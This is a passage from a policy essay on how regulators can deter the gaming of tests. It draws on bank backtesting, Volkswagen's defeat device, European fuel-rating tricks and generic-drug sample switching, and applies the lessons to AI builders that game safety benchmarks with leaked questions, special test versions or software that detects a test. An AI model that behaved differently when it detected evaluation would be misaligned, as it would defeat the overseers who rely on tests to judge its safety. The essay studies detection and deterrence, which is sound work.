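| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has this many or more | Chance that the bad model has fewer |
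|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | green | 1.50 | | |
| 5 | amber | 1.70 | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| 6 | amber | 1.76 | 4.1% | 23.7% |
| 7 | amber | 1.83 | 1.4% | 37.5% |
| 8 | amber | 1.88 | 0.4% | 52.4% |
| 9 | amber | 1.92 | 0.1% | 66.3% |
| 10 or more | red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 77.9% |

If supervisors rejected every model with five exceptions, they would reject about one accurate model in nine. If they rejected models only at ten exceptions, they would accept more than three quarters of the inaccurate ones. The Committee decided against a single cut-off for this reason.

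On these probabilities, the graduated scale raises the capital requirement by about 1.7 percent on average for an accurate model and about 21 percent for the bad model. A single jump to 2.00 at five exceptions would raise it by about 3.6 and 29 percent. The bad model's increase is therefore nearly 13 times the accurate model's under the graduated scale, but only eight times under the single jump. Scaling penalties to the strength of the evidence puts less of the burden on the innocent.

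The Committee chose the increases to bring an inaccurate model's capital roughly back to where it should have been, though, not to punish cheats. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the bad model's risk estimate is about 19 percent too low. Assuming that capital falls in proportion, a bank using it would still hold about 4 percent less capital than an honest bank after the average surcharge, so a bank that cared only about reducing its capital would prefer the bad model. Supervisors can also forbid a bank to use its model, and that threat probably deters deliberate understatement more than the surcharge does.

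Some of the smaller rules for banks would suit a safety benchmark well. If a bank can't produce the figures for a day, that day counts as an exception, so the bank doesn't benefit from losing the data. Supervisors count exceptions under two definitions of the bank's loss and use the higher count, so the bank can't choose whichever definition gives fewer exceptions.

An earlier version, the Basel Committee's *Application guidance* of December 2019, explains how supervisors should treat doubtful results. The Committee had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck", but a bank in the middle zone had to show that its model was sound or its multiplier went up. The bank could argue, for example, that markets had moved unusually. In the red zone, the increase was almost automatic. Supervisors could waive it mainly when a sudden market upheaval produced many exceptions with a single cause,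 and the Committee wanted them to do so only in extraordinary circumstances.

Failures on a safety benchmark can share a cause. A chatbot that fails ten versions of one question may have one fault rather than ten, so a regulator that counts the failures as independent will overestimate the strength of its evidence.

A chatbot regulator can collect more data than a bank supervisor, who gets only about 250 trading days a year, because it can ask more questions. Suppose a builder claims 90 percent clean replies, and the regulator retests the product on 250 new questions and objects if 33 or more replies fail. It would wrongly object to a chatbot that really does give 90 percent clean replies about 6 percent of the time, and would miss one that gives only 86 percent about a third of the time. With 1,000 questions and a threshold of 120 failures, these error rates fall to about 2 and 3 percent,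 provided the questions are independent. But a bad result on the second test shows only that the first score was too high, so the regulator would still need other evidence that the builder had gamed the test.

### Giving builders a reason to stop at mild gaming

Suppose a builder can save 20 compared with honest work by gaming mildly, such as by training on a few leaked questions, or 35 by gaming severely, such as by building in a defeat device. The regulator detects either kind of gaming with probability 0.1.

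If the fine is 100 for mild gaming and 300 for severe gaming, the builder gains 10 from the mild form and 5 from the severe form, so it chooses the mild one. If the regulator then raises the fine for mild gaming to 200, the builder no longer gains anything from it. Severe gaming still gains the builder 5, so the larger fine makes the gaming worse by leading the builder to switch to the severe form, the defeat device.

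To stop a builder from moving up to the severe form, the regulator must set the two fines far enough apart. The severe form saves the builder 15 more, so with a detection probability of 0.1 the fines must differ by at least 150. Economists call this marginal deterrence. Stanley (1995), in a second draft paper on criminals who choose among several acts, credits the idea to George Stigler's 1970 work. *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) later examined it. In Stanley's model, there is also a range in which raising a sanction increases crime, and a regulator that wants to deter rather than just punish may have to raise the sanction well beyond that range.

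In the example, fines of 200 and 350 deter both forms, so marginal deterrence matters only when the regulator can't set fines that high. If the law caps fines at 300, the builder always gains at least 5 from severe gaming. The regulator's best option using fines alone is then to keep the fine for mild gaming below 150 and tolerate some mild gaming, because a flat fine of 300 for both forms would lead to more defeat devices.

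The regulator can also look harder for the worst forms of gaming. If it detects severe gaming with probability 0.2 and mild gaming with probability 0.1, a fine of 200 for either is enough to deter both. But permanent exclusion for any offence would remove the difference between the penalties, so a builder that had already trained on leaked questions would have little to lose by going further.

### Builders that can't pay

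A company that has only 200 can't pay 350. Since it loses at most 200 if the regulator catches it, its expected penalty is 20, and gaming saves it 35. Raising the fine to 350, or to 3,500, makes no difference to this company. The regulator could raise the detection probability from 0.1 to 0.175, which would make a loss of 200 enough to deter. If the regulator can't afford that much auditing, it needs a penalty that doesn't depend on how much cash the company has when it is caught.

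A regulator could require a bond, which is money the builder deposits before the test and loses if the regulator proves gaming. This prevents the builder from paying out its profits to shareholders and leaving nothing to collect. But a builder with 200 can't deposit 350 unless a bank or insurer guarantees the rest. The guarantor would have good reason to inspect the builder, since its own money would be at risk. If the guarantor couldn't recover that money from the builder, though, the builder would still risk only its own 200.

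Bonds are also expensive for honest builders. If tying up money costs 5 percent a year, a bond of 350 held for two years costs the builder 35. Honest work then pays only if passing is worth at least 75.

Personal liability makes managers pay even when the company can't. If gaming earns a manager an extra 1 million and the detection probability is 0.1, the manager must stand to lose at least 10 million to be deterred. Few managers have that much, so the law would have to threaten their careers or their freedom. It would also have to stop companies from paying their managers' fines. False accusations are a more serious worry here, because a 2 percent chance of prison might drive careful people out of safety testing.

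Debarment, which US law uses against makers of generic drugs, takes away future business instead of present cash. If each future product would earn the builder 60, exclusion from the next three costs it 180. Adding the 200 it can pay in cash brings the penalty to 380. A one in ten chance of losing 380 is an expected loss of 38, which is more than the 35 saved by gaming. Excluding the builder from only two products would lower the expected loss to 32, which is not enough. Debarment doesn't deter a company with no future products, and its owners may start a new company, so the rule has to apply to people as well. Debarment also hurts customers if the builder is their only supplier.

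A regulator might instead turn to another company in the supply chain. Many AI products come from a small firm that adapts a large company's general-purpose model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines minimum safety levels that a regulator sets for one or both firms. If a weak minimum applies only to the small firm, the large company can do less safety work and rely on the small firm to reach the minimum. When the two would have exceeded the minimum without regulation, the finished product can become less safe than it would be without regulation. In one numerical example with three small firms, this happened to the products of two. Setting suitable minimums for both sides avoided it.

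The result concerns safety standards, not gaming, because the model assumes that firms really meet whatever standard applies to them. But it suggests caution about regulating only the firm that submits the product for testing.

### Staying out of voluntary tests

Heavy penalties are riskier when builders can refuse the test and still sell their products. If the fine is 437.5 and 2 percent of honest builders are fined by mistake, an honest builder expects to lose 8.75 by taking the test. If a good score would bring it only 8 in extra sales, it will refuse, and the public won't learn what the test would have shown about its system.

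Brundage and colleagues note that when outsiders assess a company using its confidential information, the company can strongly influence the assessment's timing and scope and whether it is published. A builder that fears a penalty can narrow the assessment long before it refuses outright. For example, it may stop handing over training logs because the logs make both true and false accusations more likely.

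Builders may also avoid checking whether their training data contains test questions. If the law punishes only intentional use of those questions, a builder that searches and finds some would commit an offence by submitting its score, while one that never searches can truthfully say it didn't know. The regulator can address this by requiring every builder to search and by treating a prompt report of leaked questions as compliance rather than an admission of guilt.

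If the regulator has the power to make the test compulsory, it can use that power to stop builders from refusing to take part. Short of that, Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, which would give builders more reason to take part. They also propose legal protection for good-faith auditing and safety research, provided auditors follow established good practice. Neither measure requires the regulator to lower the penalty for gaming.

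### Lower penalties for owning up

Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show how a regulator can reward offenders for reporting themselves. A builder that games the test and says nothing faces a one in ten chance of a fine of 350, which costs it 35 on average. The regulator can instead fine any builder that reports itself 35, or very slightly less. This deters gaming almost exactly as well, but the regulator no longer has to find the builders that report themselves, and those builders no longer risk the fine of 350. A fine of 10 for self-reporting would be too low, because a builder could game the test and report itself at a total cost of 15, much less than the 40 for honest work.

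A fine of 35 alone would leave an unsafe system on the market. Suppose the regulator requires a builder that admits gaming to do the missing safety work, but lets it keep its approval. Admitting it then costs the builder at least 40, while staying silent costs 35 on average, so the builder stays silent even if the regulator waives the fine. To get builders to report themselves, the regulator needs a higher fine for those that stay silent.

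With a fine of 500 and a detection probability of 0.1, staying silent costs a builder that gamed the benchmark 50 on average, while owning up costs 40 if there is no fine for it. No well-informed builder would have gamed at that fine, but one that put the detection probability at 0.05 might have, because it would have expected to pay only 25. If it later learns that the probability is 0.1, it has a good reason to come forward.

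The regulator can waive the fine here because the builder must still pay for the safety work. A builder that planned from the start to game the test and then admit it would pay 5 for gaming and 40 for safety work, compared with 40 for doing the work honestly. It might still gain by delaying the safety work. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a two-year delay saves about 7, more than the 5 spent on gaming. A small fine that grows with the delay would remove this advantage.

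In a model of cartels by Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013), higher fines for price fixing lead companies to spend more on avoiding detection, which can raise prices for customers instead of reducing the number of cartels. The model predicts this only when the competition authority runs a leniency programme, which reduces the fine for a company that reports a cartel it belongs to. It's not clear that the finding carries over to benchmarks, because a builder that games alone has no partners who might report it. A group of builders that shared leaked questions would be much closer to a cartel.

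## Vehicle emissions tests: defeat devices and legal test optimisation

Vehicle emissions certification in the United States is a pass mark regime. A carmaker can't sell a new model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that it meets the limits on exhaust pollution, based on a design review and a laboratory test of a prototype. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars there from model years 2009 to 2016 that met the nitrogen oxide limit in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road, some of them by a factor of 40. Nitrogen oxides help form smog and fine particles, which trigger asthma attacks and shorten lives.

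Volkswagen cheated for about seven years even though the law allowed a fine of up to $37,500 per car. That maximum was more than the list price of a 2015 diesel Jetta, which was $26,665 according to the US Congressional Research Service.

### How the software recognised a test

In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed, published series of speeds, and Volkswagen's software checked for that pattern. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2017 press release, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the car ran its pollution controls fully when the software detected a test and cut them back sharply the rest of the time.

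Volkswagen's engineers had begun work on the engine in 2006. They concluded that they could not meet the new US limit and still build a diesel that enough Americans would buy. One way to remove nitrogen oxides is a trap in the exhaust, but the car has to inject extra fuel to clean it, which somewhat reduces fuel economy and performance. Another way requires a tank of urea, which takes up space in the car. But researchers tested a BMW diesel on the road and it met its emissions targets, so the limit was technically achievable.

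Around 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode. By 2014 Volkswagen had refined the software instead of removing it, so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test, partly by checking the angle of the steering wheel. Volkswagen released the change as a software update for cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions.

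EPA had little chance of noticing the defeat device because its laboratory tests normally followed the pattern that the software recognised. It tested a few dozen vehicles a year, and testing ten times as many in the same way would not have helped.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned the work because some European diesels passed their tests but polluted far more in use. The university published its results in March 2014. California's Air Resources Board, working with EPA, then questioned Volkswagen in increasing detail. For about 18 months, Volkswagen employees blamed technical faults.

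In September 2015, EPA formally accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device and refused to certify its 2016 diesels, which stopped their sale. It also began testing every other light diesel on the US market for hidden software. About six weeks later it made the same accusation about a second group of 85,000 cars, which had larger engines, whereas the first group had escaped detection for more than five years.

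### What Volkswagen paid

The table divides the main payments by all 590,000 cars, although some of them concerned only the smaller engines.

| Payment | Amount | Per car |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | $1.45 billion | $2,460 |
| Criminal fine | $2.8 billion | $4,750 |
| Buying back or repairing cars with smaller engines, and compensating their owners | up to $10.03 billion | $17,000 |
| Fund to offset the pollution | $2.93 billion | $4,960 |
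| Investment in electric vehicles | $2 billion | $3,390 |

With smaller items, the US settlements came to about $20 billion, or $34,000 per car. The civil penalty was only 6.6 percent of the $37,500 maximum, and it also settled claims by the customs service. Adding the criminal fine brings the figure to about 19 percent. (For violations before 13 January 2009 the maximum was $32,500, so the true percentages are slightly higher.)

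The whole $34,000 matters for deterrence, since Volkswagen would have paid none of it if nobody had found the software. But the company got some value back for that money. EPA's *Volkswagen Clean Air Act Civil Settlement* explains that Volkswagen could resell the cars it bought back once it had modified them with the regulators' approval. The $2 billion for electric vehicles was also partly an investment, since Volkswagen was planning more than 30 electric models and some of the money went into charging stations, through a company it had set up.

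The settlement also required Volkswagen to remove or repair at least 85 percent of the cars with smaller engines. For each percentage point by which it fell short nationally, it would owe the pollution fund another $85 million, or about $17,000 per missing car. A single lump-sum penalty would have given the company no reason to continue once it expected to miss the target.

Other terms made repeat cheating easier to detect. Volkswagen had to separate the staff who test cars from those who design them, set up a system for whistleblowers, and test its cars with the same kind of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating. The court also put the company on probation for three years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*, a former Deputy Attorney General would oversee the company as monitor. One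 of its three convictions was for obstructing justice by destroying documents, so the concealment was charged separately from the cheating.

Holding individuals liable proved harder. A grand jury indicted six executives and employees in January 2017, but the Justice Department had arrested only one, during a visit to Miami, and believed the other five were in Germany. Managers who remain in another country have much less to fear from a regulator's threats.

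These sums look less extreme when compared with the harm. Dotson, Cassady and Alexander-Kearns (2016), in *Fixing the Foul Play*, cite an estimate by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Harvard that the excess pollution up to 2015 would shorten 59 lives, at a cost of $450 million. That is about $770 per car, over three times Trellis's estimate of $232 for three years' driving. If a fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, the civil penalty and criminal fine together would have been about right if Volkswagen had a one-in-nine chance of being caught.

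### How EPA builds a civil penalty

The Clean Air Act requires courts and EPA to consider how serious a violation was, what the violator gained, the size of its business, its compliance record, what it did to put things right, and whether it can pay the penalty and stay in business. EPA uses these factors to calculate a penalty with two main parts, economic benefit and gravity. It used this method for settlements under its *Clean Air Act Mobile Source Civil Penalty Policy* (2009), which applied during the Volkswagen case. In court, its policy was to ask for up to the legal maximum.

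EPA calculates the economic benefit by comparing what the company did with what would have happened if it had obeyed the law. If the company would have sold the same number of cars either way, the revenue cancels out and the benefit is the cost it delayed or avoided. The worked example measured the builder's gain the same way, as a saving of $35 million.

EPA's *Clean Air Act Title II Vehicle & Engine Civil Penalty Policy* (2021), which replaced the earlier version for administrative cases, lets staff who lack better information assume that a maker selling uncertified engines avoided $1 of cost per horsepower. That comes to $140 for a 140-horsepower car.

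If the company could not have made the sales honestly, EPA instead counts the profit on those sales as the benefit. Its examples include vehicles that no one could reasonably have made compliant, and vehicles with performance that a legal version couldn't offer. Volkswagen's diesels seem to fit this category, because its engineers had concluded that a compliant version would not sell.

The same change would raise the fine *F* needed in the worked example from 350 to 950, because a builder that can't pass honestly chooses between gaming, which earns it 95 − 0.1*F*, and staying out of the market, which earns it nothing. A regulator that bases its fines on the cost of safety work will therefore fail to deter builders that have no honest way to pass.

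Gravity is an extra amount for the seriousness of the violation, and EPA calculates it in three steps:

1. EPA starts with the potential harm and how likely it was. It doesn't have to prove that anyone fell ill. Damage to the certification system counts as harm too.
2. It adjusts the sum for inflation, raises it for large companies and lowers it for repairs. Under the 2021 policy, a company that acts promptly, voluntarily and thoroughly can save up to 30 percent on each vehicle it puts right. If it repairs 85 percent of them, the gravity component falls by up to 25.5 percent.
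3. It adjusts the result for culpability, cooperation and past violations. As Dotson and colleagues explain, the 2009 policy allowed increases of up to 20 percent for wilfulness or negligence, 35 percent for one earlier violation and 70 percent for several.

EPA may then reduce the total if the company can't afford it or if the case might fail in court.

The gravity amount per vehicle also falls as the number of vehicles rises, so the 400,000th illegal car adds less to the penalty than the tenth car does. This keeps penalties for mass-produced goods from becoming absurd, but it favours large-scale cheating because the company's profit on the 400,000th car may be as high as on the tenth. The same problem would arise with chatbots, since a builder can use one false score to support a product that serves millions of users.

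The Act's list does not include the chance of detection, although a court could consider it under "such other matters as justice may require". The expected-penalty rule depends on that chance. If the builder saves 35 and the detection probability is one in ten, the rule requires a penalty of 350. The benefit component recovers 35, so the gravity component has to supply the other 315. EPA's method could produce that figure only by accident, because none of its three steps accounts for how hard the violation was to find.

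### Were the earlier settlements too small?

Volkswagen's civil penalty was low compared with the legal maximum but far larger than earlier penalties. The next table uses penalties and vehicle counts that the Congressional Research Service collected for earlier defeat-device cases.

| Case | Civil penalty | Vehicles or engines | Per vehicle or engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, 1974 | $120,000 | 25,000 | $5 |
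| General Motors, 1995 | $11 million | 500,000 | $22 |
| Honda, 1998 | $12.6 million | 1.6 million | $8 |
| Ford, 1998 | $2.5 million | 60,000 | $42 |
| Seven truck engine makers, 1998 | $83.4 million | 1.29 million | $65 |
| Volkswagen, 2017 | $1.45 billion | 590,000 | $2,460 |

Volkswagen paid about 38 times as much per vehicle as the truck engine makers, 110 times as much as General Motors and 310 times as much as Honda.

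The earlier companies also had other costs. Honda agreed to spend $250 million on longer warranties and maintenance, which raised its total to about $167 per car. The truck engine makers promised to jointly invest $850 million to bring cleaner engines to market 15 months before new standards required them. With their environmental projects, that comes to about $800 per engine, though they would have had to build cleaner engines soon anyway.

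The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *Taking stock of the VW settlement agreement* (July 2016) argues that small settlements may have encouraged Volkswagen. It puts the average in earlier cases at just under $160 per vehicle. At that rate, Volkswagen would have paid about $80 million for the roughly 500,000 cars with smaller engines, when its annual operating profits exceeded €11 billion. The $160 is only a rough guide, because it includes repairs and other spending as well as fines, and the range given with it leaves out the truck engine makers. The civil penalties alone were smaller than the settlement totals.

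If compliance costs $140 a car, a maker that expects to pay a penalty of $22 a car has no financial reason to comply, even if detection is certain. If the penalty were $160, the probability of detection would have to reach 88 percent to make compliance worthwhile. Companies could also see that EPA collected little of the legal maximum. The government sued Toyota for $58 billion over environmental violations and settled for other measures and a $34 million penalty, less than a tenth of one percent of that amount.

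There is some evidence that Volkswagen reasoned this way. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative cites *New York Times* reporting that the management board repeatedly rejected staff proposals for better emissions equipment because of the cost. In its April 2016 annual report, the company still expected modest penalties. The report came out after the cheating was exposed, so it may reflect what Volkswagen told shareholders during negotiations more than what it believed in 2006.

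Volkswagen probably also thought that nobody would find the software. Suppose cheating earned it an extra $1,500 per diesel car (an invented figure). The prospect of paying $34,000 per car would have deterred it only if it thought the chance of detection was above 4.4 percent. If it expected to pay only the civil penalty, it would have had to think the chance was above 61 percent. If it put the chance at 1 percent, deterring it would have taken a payment of $150,000 per car, four times the legal maximum.

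So the old settlements were too small, but raising them might not have stopped Volkswagen while EPA relied on a test that the cars' software could recognise. Bad publicity was not much of a substitute for penalties. Volkswagen's shares lost 22 percent of their value, but its worldwide sales in 2015 fell by only 2 percent.

### Defeat devices after Volkswagen

Penalties for large manufacturers have stayed far above the old level. In 2019, Fiat Chrysler agreed to pay a civil penalty of $305 million for about 100,000 diesel vehicles, or roughly $3,000 each. In 2020, Daimler agreed to pay $875 million for about 250,000 vehicles, or $3,500 each. In a settlement announced in December 2023, the engine maker Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion for nearly a million engines for Ram pickup trucks. That was the largest civil penalty under the Clean Air Act so far, but it was only about $1,700 per engine.

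The first two cases are weak evidence about deterrence. The Fiat Chrysler and Daimler vehicles dated from model year 2016 or earlier, so the companies had designed them before anybody knew what Volkswagen would pay. The cases mainly suggest that regulators had become better at detecting defeat devices.

The Cummins case is more troubling because the government alleged that defeat devices remained in its new engines until model year 2019, four years after Volkswagen's were exposed. Cummins admitted no wrongdoing. It was also one of the truck engine makers that settled in 1998, when it paid a penalty of about $63 per engine. A large penalty for one company may do little to make another change a product it sells, because withdrawing the product would invite questions about the units already sold. A reduced penalty for self-reporting could help in such cases.

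Not every penalty rose. Harley-Davidson settled in 2016 for $12 million over 340,000 devices that altered motorcycle engines and 12,000 uncertified motorcycles, or about $34 per item. The maximum penalty for selling a defeat device as a separate part was $3,750 at the time, a tenth of the maximum for a car. We also can't infer from a list of cases how many companies the Volkswagen case deterred, because the list leaves out both the companies that gave up cheating and those that still cheat undetected.

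In July 2025, the US Congress cut the civil penalty for missing fuel-economy standards to zero but left the Clean Air Act's penalties for defeat devices in place. Carmakers that face no fine for missing a standard don't need to cheat to meet it, but their only financial reason to meet it honestly is whatever extra customers will pay for a car that uses less fuel.

### How European carmakers widened the gap within the rules

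In Europe, the gap between test results and performance on the road grew without much need for hidden software. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) studies official fuel consumption ratings, which regulators also use to calculate carbon dioxide emissions. Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on those ratings. The European Union then announced a limit on the average emissions of each carmaker's new cars, which it enforced from 2012 and tightened until 2015. If carmakers had changed nothing, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several countries also began to tax cars according to their ratings.

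The ratings came from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. Independent laboratories ran it, but the carmakers paid them, and the rules left a lot open. No rule expressly stopped a maker from submitting a modified car. Makers could:

- take out optional equipment to save weight;
- remove side mirrors and roof racks;
- tape over the seams in the bodywork;
- over-inflate the tyres;
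- tune the engine to do well at the speeds used in the test.

A customer would call a car with taped seams and no mirrors a special version, much like an extra-cautious chatbot that a builder submits for testing but doesn't sell. But preparing a car this way was hard to call an offence under the European rules. An engine tuned for the test is closer to a defeat device, and the boundary between the two depends on details that the makers know best.

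Reynaert and Sallee measured the gap using records from a Dutch fuel-card company whose cardholders mostly drive company cars. At each fill-up, the card recorded the litres bought and the driver entered the odometer reading. After removing unreliable entries, the researchers had data on 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015. They calculated real consumption by dividing the litres by the distance driven. The gap is the percentage by which this exceeds the official figure.

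For cars first released in 1998, the gap between official and real fuel consumption was about 12 percent. It stayed fairly steady until the policy began, then rose to almost 55 percent for cars released in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, but real consumption fell only to 5.9. About 65 percent of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false.

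Company-car drivers may drive harder than other people, which would inflate the gap in every year but would explain the rise only if their driving had also changed. The increase remains after allowing for the model, fuel type, time of driving and distance driven. Allowing for the age of the car reduces it from about 41 percentage points to 34. The gap grew for every large make, including Renault, Toyota and Ford, and the spread between models did not grow. It looks as if the whole industry learned the same ways to game the test, rather than a few companies cheating, but the data can't show which of those methods were legal.

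### Who gained from the gaming

Reynaert and Sallee find that most car buyers were probably better off overall, even though they paid for fuel savings they didn't get. They modelled how people choose cars and simulated the Dutch market of 2007, assuming that makers exaggerated fuel savings by 5 percent and that every buyer believed them.

Gaming the test affects both what buyers choose and what they pay. Some buyers trust the rating and choose the wrong car, or buy a car when they shouldn't. Without an efficiency standard, a better rating lets makers charge more. Under a standard, an honest maker has to get customers to buy more efficient cars than they would otherwise choose, so it raises the price of its less efficient models. A maker that games the test avoids this, and buyers share in the saving.

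| Simulated policy, with 5 percent gaming | Loss from wrong choices | Effect of prices | Net effect per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | −€17 | −€7 | −€24 |
| 5 percent cut, met by changing which cars sell | −€17 | +€232 | +€215 |
| 10 percent cut, met by changing which cars sell | −€13 | +€628 | +€615 |
| 5 percent cut, met with cheap fuel-saving technology | −€17 | −€358 | −€375 |

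In the last row, gaming deprived buyers of technology that the standard was meant to bring and that they would have welcomed. Which row is most realistic depends on what honest compliance would have cost. The simulation also treats gaming as a one-off cost and leaves out what the maker spends on it.

Many of the people harmed by the extra emissions live outside Europe or are not yet born. At $40 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the shortfall in emission cuts cost about $1.2 billion a year across Europe between 2010 and 2014. Reynaert and Sallee do not count this cost in the buyers' surplus or claim that gaming is good for society.

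A regulator can't count on customers to complain about gaming, because they may gain from it. The users of an AI system could also gain if the safety work that its builder avoided would have made the product slower or more expensive, and if the risk falls mostly on other people.

Honest carmakers had a stronger reason to complain, but also a strong reason to game the test themselves. In the simulation, a maker that games alone raises its profit by 20 percent without a standard and 38 percent with one. A maker that stays honest while all the others game loses 10 percent of its profit without a standard and 16 percent with one. Makers therefore needed the rating to meet the limit, and buyers also used it to compare cars.

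### Why Europe changed the test

Larger fines could have done little to stop carmakers from taping seams and using hard tyres in tests if the rules allowed it. From 2017, the European Union therefore replaced its laboratory test with one that had more realistic driving and stricter rules on the car's condition. Some operators of AI leaderboards later replaced their tests too. A new test can remove the gain from a known trick without proof of a company's intent. It also applies equally to every maker, so no firm loses sales by being the first to stop using the trick.

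Software could still recognise the pattern of a more realistic laboratory test. From 2017 the European Union also required nitrogen oxides to be measured on the road, using the kind of portable equipment that exposed Volkswagen. New cars have since had to carry meters that record their actual fuel use, so regulators can track how far it differs from the official rating without commissioning a study.

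The Congressional Research Service noted in 2016 that European emissions standards applied only when a car was produced, with no later surveillance testing like that in the United States. National authorities approved cars for the whole European market and had little reason to be strict with carmakers that employed thousands of people in their own countries. Since September 2020, a new regulation has required those authorities to check cars already on sale and has let the European Commission run its own tests and fine carmakers up to €30,000 per vehicle for violations.

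That maximum is close to the American one, and the American experience suggests that the Commission may collect much less. Even so, a fine of €2,500 per car would be twice the average €1,250 that carmakers originally faced for missing the emissions limit. It would deter a maker that could avoid the €1,250 by cheating only if the probability of detection were at least one in two.

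## Generic drug makers that submitted a rival's product: exclusion from the market

In the late 1980s, some American makers of generic drugs sent the laboratory a rival's product instead of their own. This was simpler than Volkswagen's approach of making cars behave differently during tests.

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug. Its maker sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an abbreviated application, which relies on the original's approval instead of new trials of safety and effectiveness. The maker must show that the copy is bioequivalent to the original. To test this, volunteers take each product, and a laboratory measures how much of the active ingredient reaches their blood and how quickly. If the results are close enough, the FDA treats the two drugs as interchangeable.

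A generic drug maker that puts the brand-name drug in its own capsules for testing is comparing that drug with itself, so it will almost certainly pass, and the test provides no evidence about the copy patients will take. An AI builder does much the same when it submits a model version it does not sell, as Meta did with its Llama 4 entry on an AI leaderboard.

### Two false copies of one drug

Vitarine and Bolar, both based in New York, each cheated with its copy of Dyazide, SmithKline's drug for high blood pressure. US sales of Dyazide fell from $320 million in 1987 to $153 million in 1988 after the copies arrived, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet.

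A Vitarine employee cracked open capsules of SmithKline's drug and had the contents tested as Vitarine's own, according to a 1989 *Wall Street Journal* account summarised by IRE, an association of investigative journalists. Vitarine's chief executive admitted the switch, the company withdrew the drug, and FDA moved to take 25 Vitarine products off the market permanently. The company's head of research went to prison for 27 months. Pink Sheet's *Bolar Vitarine and Execs Raisfeld and Jordan Indicted* reports that he had substituted six brand-name drugs.

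The switches came to light during a bribery investigation. In July 1988, a House of Representatives subcommittee began looking into payments by generic drug companies to FDA staff. FDA later found that every company that had made these payments had also submitted fraudulent applications.

Bolar's contract laboratory, PharmaKinetics, had missed an earlier chance to expose the company. The Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported* describes a 1982 letter in which the laboratory questioned the identity of a Bolar sample. Bolar then sent tablets that looked genuine, the testing continued, and FDA approved the drug. FDA found the letter only years later.

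The laboratory tested Bolar's supposed copy of Dyazide in late 1986. In June 1989, after hearing about Vitarine, the laboratory's former chief scientist, Mark Perkal, examined Bolar's samples and found that they contained SmithKline's drug. He told the government in December 1990, when it was clear that prosecutors would indict two of Bolar's top executives, according to Pink Sheet's *Former PharmaKinetics Exec Perkal Sentenced to Four Months Home Detention*. An evaluator that keeps the samples it tested can still expose a switch years later, but only if someone examines them and reports what they find.

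Bolar sold $140 million of the false copy between August 1987 and January 1990, according to prosecutors quoted in the Roanoke Times' *Drug Firm Said to Give FDA False Test Product* (1991). They charged the company with 20 counts, each carrying a fine of up to $500,000. Bolar pleaded guilty and paid $10 million, about the legal maximum but only 7 percent of the sales.

Bolar later paid $40 million to SmithKline, $7 million to another brand-name company, Warner-Lambert, and $2.7 million to the government for selling it untested drugs. If Bolar's profit on the false copy was 30 percent of sales (an invented figure), it made $42 million. The $10 million criminal fine alone could not have deterred Bolar, even if it had been certain to be caught. All four payments together, $59.7 million, would have deterred it only if it had thought the chance of being caught was above 70 percent.

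Losing its products probably hurt Bolar more. The Department of Justice's *Circa Pharmaceuticals Pays U.S. $2.7 Million to Resolve Liability* (1996), which uses the company's later name, says that Bolar agreed to withdraw virtually all of its FDA-approved generic drugs. The Los Angeles Times' *Settlement Will Cost Bolar $40 Million* reports that it gave up 150 drugs.

Across the whole scandal, Lachman Consultants (2014) count convictions of 22 companies and 70 people, and $50 million in fines.

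### No review until the data are reliable

FDA's first lasting response was the integrity policy it set out in *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991). If a pattern of wrongful acts raises a significant question about a company's data, FDA checks whether the data are reliable and generally puts off the scientific review of the affected applications until it knows. If it finds fraudulent data, it normally refuses or withdraws approval. The company then has to submit a new application instead of sending better data for the old one, and its most senior responsible executive has to certify that the new application's contents are true.

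To get reviews moving again, a company ordinarily has to:

1. cooperate fully with federal investigations;
2. remove everyone who may have been involved from authority over matters that FDA regulates;
3. search its applications for other wrongdoing with the help of outside consultants, whose reports go to FDA and the company at the same time;
4. commit in writing to a plan for preventing a repeat.

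FDA then inspects the company again to see whether it has done these things.

FDA doesn't have to prove intent, because carelessness can make data just as unreliable. It can also stop reviewing applications that have no known fault. In most cases where it found fraud or discrepancies in one application, it found more in the company's other applications.

When FDA announced the policy, it said that delaying a review was not a sanction. But the effect on the company is similar, because it loses sales of new drugs with every month of delay. A company with many pending applications also has more to lose than a company with one. Because the company has to show that its data are reliable, destroying records doesn't help it once FDA is suspicious, just as a bank gains nothing by losing a day's trading figures.

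The policy does little to encourage self-reporting. During the consultation, one respondent pointed out that a company that discovers fraud has no incentive to report it if it thinks FDA is unlikely to find it. FDA agreed that the issue was important but left it to its wider policy on sanctions.

### What the 1992 Act added

FDA had no express power to debar anyone until the U.S. Congress passed the *Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992*. The Act requires debarment in some cases and permits it in others:

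| Who | Main triggers | Debarment | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Federal felony conviction, after the Act, for conduct relating to a generic drug application | mandatory | 1 to 10 years; permanent for a repeat within 10 years |
| Individual | Federal felony conviction relating to the approval or regulation of any drug | mandatory | permanent |
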